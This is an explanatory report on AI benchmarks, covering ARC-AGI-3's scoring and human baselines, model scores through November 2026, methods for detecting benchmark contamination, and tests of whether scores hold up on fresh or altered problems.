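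A system that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, at human pace, scores 1 ÷ 15, or 6.7%, on that game. The best score at launch was 0.37%, about what a system would get by doing this in three of the 55 semi-private games and scoring zero in the other 52.

At launch, h was the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize soon changed this rule, and the revision of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April 2026 uses the "upper median", which is the middle result or, if there are two, the upper one. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player in 14, a system that needed 28 would score 13% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

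The revision also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that very efficient play on one level can offset some inefficiency on another, and it capped the score for the whole game. The paper's text and formula are inconsistent about how the 1.15 applies. Under the new rule, the best launch score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place. Both scores are so close to zero that the order hardly matters, but the revised figures are the right ones to compare with later scores.

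### Do humans solve 100%?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test with the lines "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 0.26% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Gemini scored slightly higher. ARC Prize's data don't support the conclusion that a typical person completes every game, though readers could easily draw it from the 100% figure.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody explained the games to them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more solvers.

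The 100% human figure follows from how ARC Prize chose the games, because any game that people couldn't solve went back to its developer. It means that at least two out of ten people finished each game in the test, so the success rate on the hardest games could be as low as 20%. It doesn't mean that anyone finished all the games. The human figure for ARC-AGI-2 means the same thing. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, tested over 400 people in San Diego, and AI Engineer, in notes on his conference talk, points out that every puzzle was solvable by people, not that every participant solved every puzzle.

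The 100% human figure is still useful. If a few untrained people out of ten can finish a game in under half an hour, the game doesn't depend on expert knowledge or a lucky guess, and a system with general intelligence should be able to finish it too. But the figure is misleading next to an AI score because, as The Decoder noted at launch, the two are on different scales. For the human figure, a game counts as solved if at least two people finished it, however many moves they took. The AI figure comes from a single system and includes a squared penalty for wasted moves.

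OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale on the public games. The average can be this far below 100%, even though the baseline is human, because slow players lose a lot, fast players gain almost nothing, and those who give up get zero. Suppose four people try a level. Three finish it, in 10, 14 and 28 actions, and one gives up. The baseline is the median of those who finished, which is 14 actions. Leaving aside the small bonus for beating the baseline, the four scores are 100%, 100%, 25% and 0%, and the average is 56%.

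The 48% also calls for caution. OpenAI published it while arguing that the official test had underrated OpenAI's model, which reached 38.3% on the same games in the company's preferred set-up. The hidden games are harder, so more people would presumably leave levels unfinished there, which would lower the average. On the other hand, many testers may not have tried very hard. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the roughly 20 allowed per game, and giving up cost testers only the $5 bonus. ARC Prize removed the sessions of people who rushed through games with little effort and counted only attempts of more than 30 actions, but this can't have caught everyone who lost interest. The 48% is probably a fair estimate of how well paid strangers did, but it doesn't reliably show how well they could have done.

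ARC Prize defended the launch baseline by saying that the second-best result excludes a freak performance and still represents a capable human. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued more broadly that ordinary people handle the games without instructions or special tools, so a truly general AI should too. This is a good argument for giving AI systems the same games under the same bare conditions, but it doesn't justify printing 100% beside 0.26% as if they measured the same thing. Still, the critics' correction would not have changed the main finding at launch, because a gap between 48% and less than 1% is also very large.

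By September the baseline mattered much less for the best systems. In the set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize summarised this as beating the "median tested human", which slightly understates the result. The baseline is the median of only the players who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone tested.

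The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. It now reports an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models that learn a game's mechanics generally play it about as efficiently as people do. If that holds for earlier models too, the squared penalty lowered their scores only a little, and they scored low mostly because they left levels unfinished.

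### The scores from 2019 to November 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took the longest to rise. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, reached about 20% by brute-force search, and four years later the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000 per puzzle, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize (2025) called this the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. Less than a year later Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for $0.49 per puzzle, about a four-hundredth of what o3 cost for a similar score.

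Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. When the test launched in March 2025, eWeek reported 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1. In the middle of that year, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* listed Claude Opus 4 as the leader with 8.6%. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won that autumn's competition with 24.03%, in a field of 1,455 teams according to Chollet and colleagues. Contest entries were limited to about $0.20 per puzzle, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. In December 2025 the best verified system, which the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, according to a copy of ARC Prize's results post on Longterm Wiki. Half a year later the best scores were around 90%.

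Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely changed in the first two months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026, gives the two models 0.43% and 0.18%, no better than the rescored launch results. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had changed the system prompt by then without retesting the older models, so this score isn't directly comparable with theirs. The large gains came in July and September. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2%, nearly four times GPT-5.6's score from two weeks before, and Astra doubled that within six weeks.

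The most recent figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list that runs to 20 November 2026. It has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The score listed for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches Astra's run with preserved reasoning, not the 62.7% from the Standard harness, a minimal set-up that is the same for every developer. The newest scores may well come from runs with preserved reasoning too, so they can't be assumed to be comparable with the 62.7%. The table uses the Standard figure for Astra and marks the later scores.

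| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None (ARC-AGI-1 published) | — | — | — | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2020 | First contest winner | about 20% (private set) | — | — | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2024 | Best entry in ARC Prize 2024 | 53.5% (private set) | — | — | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | about 75%, or 88% at higher cost | — | — | *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* |
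| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | — | 8.6% | — | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | NVARC | — | 24.0% (private set) | — | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | — | — | *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | — | 54% | — | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; Opus 4.6 after rescoring | — | — | 0.37%; 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
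| Spring 2026 | Opus 4.8 | — | — | 1.5% | ARC Prize |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | — | ARC Prize |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% (Standard harness) | ARC Prize, launch-day results |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% (harness not named) | ARC Prize |
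| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% (harness not named) | ARC Prize |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% (harness not named) | ARC Prize |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% (harness not named) | ARC Prize |

ARC-AGI-1 is clearly saturated: it no longer separates the best systems, and ten entries in ARC Prize's list have the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the leaders either, at least with a generous harness, though the Standard harness might. Other systems still score far lower on it. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores would have led the field a year earlier, so skill at that test's grid puzzles evidently doesn't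 carry over to ARC-AGI-3's games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly that some people suspected developers had trained for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning, which is fair because a couple of games is little evidence. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came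 from practice.

### ARC Prize 2026 and the next test

The 2026 competition has $2 million in prizes and two tracks, one for each of the newer tests. No entry reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. This is the last year for ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation has promised to pay that track's grand prize to the best team whatever its score. Entrants must publish their code to receive prize money.

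ARC Prize has awarded the first round of milestone prizes on the ARC-AGI-3 track. The third-placed entry, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, keeps a memory of what it has tried. It shows each board as an image to Gemma-4-31B, a model that runs locally, and asks it for the next move. Murad had also built a system to generate several candidate moves and pick the best, but the highest-scoring run used none of it.

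At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, talked about releasing a new test every year up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In September 2026 the foundation was still deciding what the next generation should measure, and named two candidates, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) and open-ended innovation. Neither will be easy to score, because all the ARC tests so far have depended on tasks with a definite end that a computer can check.

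## How can one tell whether a model has seen the test?

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model has seen a test, but almost never that it hasn't. This is why ARC Prize hides the tasks it uses for scoring. Most other benchmarks publish their questions, often with the answers, and copies spread across the web pages used to train language models. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test items, or material similar enough to raise the score.

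### Four degrees of exposure

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure". For example, a list that contains the number 1 and a second list with 2 and 3 in it should become the plain list 1, 2, 3. A model can meet this problem in training in at least four ways:

1. The exact item. A web page reprints the question and its solution, and the model learns to recite them.
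2. A paraphrase. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found one in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. It is a function that takes a list that "may contain other lists" and returns all the elements. Both the wording and the code differ from MBPP's.
3. An equivalent problem. An exercise might ask for every file in a folder, including the files in its subfolders. It shares almost no words with the MBPP question, but the same procedure solves both.
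4. Dense coverage. A computer generates millions of exercises on lists, and the model practises until hardly any list problem is unfamiliar.

Spiesberger and colleagues call paraphrases and equivalent problems "semantic duplicates", and they call training on them "soft contamination". They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

Training a model on exercises that densely cover the possible problems can raise its score on a secret test without any leak. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its first two tests. Suppose every problem in a secret test applies two list operations in a row, chosen from a set of 100. There are then 10,000 possible combinations. A developer who has seen a few public examples can work out the format, generate a million exercises and train the model on each combination about 100 times. This method depends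 on the public and secret problems following the same recipe, so *ARC-AGI-3* advises designers to make hidden tasks different in kind from anything they publish.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone who needs working code loses nothing if the model was trained on many similar examples. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their work and accept that a developer may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training. But a high score from such a model can't support the claim that it can solve new kinds of problem.

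### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test. A program cuts each test item into short runs of words or characters and flags any training document that contains one. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. MBPP's flattening question is only ten words long, so it could never trigger the 13-word rule on its own.

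Only someone with the training data can search it for test questions, and for most leading models that means the developer. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that such filters can fail because of bugs and often cover only some benchmarks, and that outsiders have to take the results on trust. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 filtered their data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training sets. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

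Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues converted 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text, including a 1% sample of the pretraining data, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. For each test item, they collected the nearest matches and had another language model judge whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then ran published filters on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP.

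Counts of items with "at least one duplicate" are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Even if it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of getting a false duplicate. In a check against hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result looks safe regardless, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, and it could also be too low because the search skipped 99% of the pretraining data.

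### Asking for the hidden answer option

Outsiders who can't see the training data can test the model with a multiple-choice question. They hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is right, and ask it to write the hidden one. A model that wasn't trained on the question should usually fail, because the question's author could have chosen many other wrong answers. The method needs only ordinary access to the model.

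Asking a model to guess a hidden answer option works poorly when the options are predictable. If a question asks for the largest planet and offers Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and a hidden option, a model could easily guess "Uranus" without having seen the question. The method also misses a model that has learned the question and its answer but not the wrong options, and it can't be used on problems without options, such as those in MBPP.

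Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this method to audit MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 513 questions. In one task the model had to supply a wrong option that had been hidden, and in another it had to supply a word missing from the question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half the words of the hidden option, or the exact missing word. On average this flagged 72.5% of the questions, and they conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of them.

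The conclusion doesn't follow from a comparison with random guessing. Random guessing would almost never produce the missing word, but pretraining teaches a model to predict words from their context, so it should be able to complete many sentences it has never seen. The results should have been compared with results on similar questions written after the models were trained. The rate at which the models reproduced the hidden option word for word is more informative. It was only 14.2%, and that includes some easy guesses.

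The results for DeepSeek-R1 are especially odd. It never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it got at least half the words of the option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model. In a separate experiment, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, when guessing gives 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization", in which the model stores what the options are about but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that their program misread R1's output. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and a long text will contain half the words of many short options by chance.

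The audit also searched the web and found 13.8% of the MMLU questions online with their answers, but this doesn't show that any particular model trained on them. It estimated that contamination adds three to five points, depending on the field, by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed 0.4, rather than by measuring the effect directly.

In the remaining experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions to describe their subjects indirectly, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Indirect questions are probably harder for people too, so memorised wording can explain only part of this drop. The audit's figures are also inconsistent, since another table gives the original average as 66.0%.

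### Comparing probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and training raises the probability of the texts it trains on. A very high probability can therefore be a sign that the model has seen a text, but the text may also be probable because it is simple. Two methods account for this by using the test itself as the comparison.

Oren and colleagues compare different orders of the same questions. Suppose that the makers of a test put its questions in random order before publishing the file. A model that has never met the file has no reason to prefer this order to any other. The tester shuffles the questions 99 times and obtains the model's probability for all 100 versions. Without exposure, the published version is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. In general, if k of m shuffled versions are at least as probable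 as the published one,

p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

This p-value is the chance that a model that had not seen the test would rank the published order at least this high. The formula adds one to both counts because the published order is counted along with the shuffles. With 99 shuffles, first place gives p = 0.01 and fifth place (k = 4) gives p = 0.05. With that many shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles.

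To get round this limit, Oren and colleagues cut the test into 50 pieces. For each piece, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of shuffled versions. They then use a t-test to check whether the differences tend to be above zero. In a trial, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that included ten test sets, each planted from 1 to 100 times. Their method clearly detected the sets that appeared ten times or more, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. For one of these sets the p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. The simpler method would have needed some 100 billion shuffles to match that.

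When Oren and colleagues applied the method to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, used the same idea on small open models and flagged several multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD. Some of these may be false alarms. XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, and a model may assign a higher probability to a file that keeps them together than to a shuffled one, even if it never trained on that file. The method also fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model trained only on paraphrases. It also requires the model's probabilities for text the tester chooses, which companies rarely provide for their leading models.

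CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, needs the same access. It asks whether an example from the same test helps the model:

1. Record the average log-probability of the words in one test item.
2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure the same words again.
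3. Repeat this for every item. The score is the percentage of items whose probability went down.

The extra item usually helps a model that was not trained on the test, because it shows the style and format of the questions. A model that was trained on the test has already learned these, and the extra item tends to disrupt its recall. The score is the percentage of items for which the probability goes down, so 850 of 1,000 items gives a score of 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning.

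In tests on models whose training data is public, CoDeC gave a randomly chosen dataset the model had trained on a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. Three older methods did so between 76% and 90% of the time. But a single score is harder to interpret. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, for instance because their items were so varied that seeing an extra one didn't help the model.

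CoDeC scores also rise when a model has trained on similar material. A model trained on some MMLU questions got high CoDeC scores even on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. CoDeC is therefore the only one of these methods that can detect dense coverage, but it can't distinguish dense coverage from a leak. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a test was in the training data.

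Small changes of format can also hide exposure from CoDeC. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model Qwen3-4B scored 28.2%, compared with 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates the set. The score dropped to 0% on the paper's new version of the set, which gives plus, minus, times and divide different meanings. The word problems were unchanged, so if the model had memorised the originals, it had also memorised these. The extra item probably raised the probabilities because it showed how the new definitions are written.

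*DyePack* describes how benchmark designers can prepare for this problem by hiding special items in a test before publishing it. In a simplified version, the designer adds three questions that have no right answer and randomly picks one of ten possible answers to each. A model that gives all three chosen answers has either trained on the test or matched them by luck, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The method doesn't require the model's probabilities, but it can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

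| Method | What the tester needs | Exact items | Paraphrases and equivalent problems | Dense coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Yes, if the filter works | Rarely | No |
| Hidden answer options | Ordinary access to the model | Sometimes, but good guesses look the same | Rarely | No |
| Shuffled order | Probabilities for chosen texts | Yes, if training kept the published order | No | No |
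| CoDeC | Probabilities for chosen texts | Usually | Often | Yes, but it looks like a leak |
| Planted items | Preparation before publication | Yes | Only if the copies include the planted items | No |

### How much does exposure raise a score?

Evidence that a model has seen a test doesn't mean that its score is inflated. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with as many as 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained without the test. Scores jumped at about 100 copies, which made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text.

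However, even a single copy of the test clearly affected the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolated how high a probability an uncontaminated model would give the reference solutions with unlimited computation. Almost every model that had trained on one copy gave them a higher probability than that. A method based on probabilities may therefore correctly detect that a model has seen a test even when this did not raise its score.

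The contaminated models had only learned to recite. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to about zero. Adding randomness to the choice of each word also lowered scores. Raising the setting that controls this randomness, called temperature, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about two. Longer training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination.

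But none of these models could have solved competition mathematics problems without having seen the answers, so they could gain only by reciting them. Larger models can also gain on problems they have not seen, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of long reasoning problems set in stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which had no rewritten versions in the training data. The model had evidently learned how to handle problems of this type. Part of the gain may come from imitation, because the training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

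They call such gains shallow generalisation if they reach the other items of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that the MuSR gains are shallow is weak. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories didn't change, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test from the start. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy by seven points on the untouched half and from 55% to 67% on a separate programming test, so those gains were not shallow.

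Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of contamination, meant to be realistic. In Olmo's data, about 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given MBPP problem, so they built a training set of 10,000 examples that included four rewritten copies of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems than versions trained without the copies. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the uncontaminated version got worse during training. The amount of contamination is realistic for simple programming problems but perhaps not for MuSR, since the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems. The experiment therefore shows that soft contamination can raise scores, but not that published MuSR scores are ten points too high.

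### Two traces in leading models

Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code in its reasoning, although its prompt never mentioned the code: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Finding this trace required no special method. ARC material must have been in the training data, though *ARC-AGI-3* leaves open whether Google put it there on purpose.

The line doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzle, or that its score depended on what it had seen. Renumbering the colours and running the test again would give better evidence about the score. If the model had learned to solve puzzles only with the familiar numbering, its score should fall.

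The other case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model has to repair the software so that it passes the project's own tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise the audit behind this decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

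Faulty tests lower a model's score, while memorised solutions raise it. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Reproducing a solution is strong evidence that the model had met that problem, but it doesn't show how many others the model had met or what it would have scored without them. The two findings are most damaging together, because when a test requires a detail that the problem description never mentions, a model working only from the description will often fail, while one that has memorised the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore partly reflect better recall.

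### Can anyone rule contamination out?

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on mathematical grounds that AGI is impossible, conclude that contamination "can rarely be ruled out" and that this makes a score weaker evidence of ability. They cite a 2026 review of 55 studies by Erfan Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which found no detection method that is reliable for every type of contamination, level of access and stage of training.

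It is rarely possible to rule out that a model has seen the test, as with GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's training data. The hidden games have no answer options to cover and no published order to shuffle, so checks that rely on these can't be used. CoDeC would at least require word probabilities from Astra, and a high CoDeC score still wouldn't show whether Astra had seen a leaked game or practiced heavily on similar ones.

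Scores can still be informative when a model has seen the test, because the effect may be small. Ten copies of MATH in the training data made no visible difference to small models, and rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped Olmo 3. When Zawalski and colleagues ran CoDeC on more than 40 recent models and a range of popular benchmarks, most CoDeC scores were well below the warning level, and the largest models generally had very low ones. The survey covered models that give testers access to word probabilities, so its results may not apply to the closed models at the top of the rankings. Landgrebe and Smith themselves grant that a model may have the ability even if the benchmark is compromised.

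A ten-point gain from soft contamination could easily change the order of models that are a few points apart, but it couldn't explain a rise from below 1% to over 60%, as on ARC-AGI-3. Dense coverage might explain a rise that large, because no experiment has set an upper limit on what it can add, and a developer can keep generating exercises for as long as they help. Dense coverage is therefore the more serious worry for large gains on secret tests, and it is also the kind of exposure that these methods are worst at identifying.

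Developers could remove some of the doubt by letting outsiders search their training data, but at present they have little reason to. Olmo 3's contamination is documented because its developers published everything, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that its data is unusually bad. They expect the much larger collections behind leading models to contain more duplicates, but nobody outside those companies can count them.

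## Do scores hold up on fresh or altered problems?

The strongest models have mostly kept their scores when given new problems of a familiar kind, while some weaker models lost several points. Testers don't need to know what the training data contained, because they use problems the model can't have seen and compare its score on them with its score on the published test. There are five common ways to get such problems.

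| Method | What the tester does | What a drop in score suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New twins | Has people write new problems in the style of the old ones | The model had memorised the old problems or fitted them too closely | The new problems are harder |
| Templates | Swaps the names and numbers in old problems | The model relied on the original wording or answer | The new numbers are larger or more awkward |
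| Changed rules | Sets a familiar task under an unfamiliar rule | The model learned the usual case, not the general procedure | The model misread the rule, or the new task takes more steps |
| Dated problems | Compares problems published before and after the training data ended | The training data contained the earlier problems | The later problems are harder |
| Generated problems | Has a program build new problems from a recipe | The model had memorised published problems from the same program | The new batch contains more of the difficult types |

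### One word problem in four forms

A single school problem can show how much the choice of alteration matters.

| Form | Problem | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 31 rolls. How many are left? | 72 − 31 = 41 | |
| New names and numbers | A grower packs 47 crates with 386 apples each and sells 9,458 apples. How many are left? | 18,142 − 9,458 = 8,684 | 41 |
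| Irrelevant clause | The original, plus "Five of the rolls have sesame seeds." | 41 | 36 |
| Changed rule | The original, with every number written in base nine | 73 − 31 = 42 | 41 |

In base nine, "12" means one nine and two ones, which is eleven. Six trays therefore hold sixty-six rolls, or seven nines and three ones, written "73". Taking away "31" leaves "42". The designer has to choose numbers that give different answers in base nine and base ten. If the baker had sold "45" rolls, the answer would be "27" in both bases, and a model that worked in base ten would still get it right.

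The wrong answers are often more informative than the score. A model that answers 41 to the apple problem is probably reciting a memorized answer, whereas one that answers 8,694 made a subtraction error. An answer of 36 to the third problem means the model subtracted the five sesame rolls just because they appeared in the problem.

Suppose a model solves 184 of 200 original problems and 160 of 200 renumbered ones. Its scores are 92% and 80%, so the gap is 12 points. But the renumbered problems may simply be harder, as the apple problem is for anyone without a calculator. To allow for this, the tester needs a control, such as a group of people or a model whose training ended before the originals came out. If the control scores 90% and 83%, the part of the gap that difficulty doesn't explain is

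(92 − 80) − (90 − 83) = 5 points

With 200 problems in each set, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The remaining 5 points are much less certain because the control's scores also have sampling error. The subtraction also works only if the control has a similar score on the original problems, because a model that solves 10% of them can't lose 12 points, however hard the new problems are.

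### GSM1k and the search for a fair twin

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on two sets of school mathematics problems: GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, and GSM1k, which contains 1,205 new problems. People wrote the GSM1k problems for the data company Scale AI, without help from language models.

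To match the difficulty of GSM8K, each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote new ones that took the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. This and a further audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then dropped 170 more so that the answers in the two sets were about equally large, because earlier research had found that models make more mistakes with large numbers even when nothing else changes.

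The team then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. This trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in difficulty, and it measured speed more than accuracy. Two models from before GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets, though they were probably too weak for a difference to show. The best evidence that the new set isn't much harder is that the Claude models scored slightly higher on it.

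The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models showed a drop, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. This relationship accounted for about a third of the variation in rank (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. Training on close imitations of GSM8K could have had a similar effect.

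Even the models with large gaps had learned something that carried over to new problems. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, since it scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, and it can't have memorised those.

The leading models may have held steady because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models became good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This argument is sensible, but it rests on a single case. A simpler reason to expect small gaps among the top models is that a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from memorising the old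 ones.

Errors in the old test also complicate the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives rates of invalid questions that range from 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% for GSM8K. Leading models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so many of these flaws must be mild enough for a model to guess what the question meant, unless the models had learned the published answers. A carefully audited new version of the test has fewer such flaws, which should help a model that works from the text but not one that relies on memorized answers to the old test.

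### Changed names and numbers

Writing and checking a thousand problems takes a lot of work, but a template can produce new ones with almost none. The baker problem becomes "[name] fills [x] trays with [y] rolls each and sells [z]", where z is at most x times y. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by a team at Apple, used templates to make 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions. Each model therefore has 50 scores on nominally the same questions, and for several models these scores varied widely. For every model except GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, they also differed significantly from the score on the original 100 questions.

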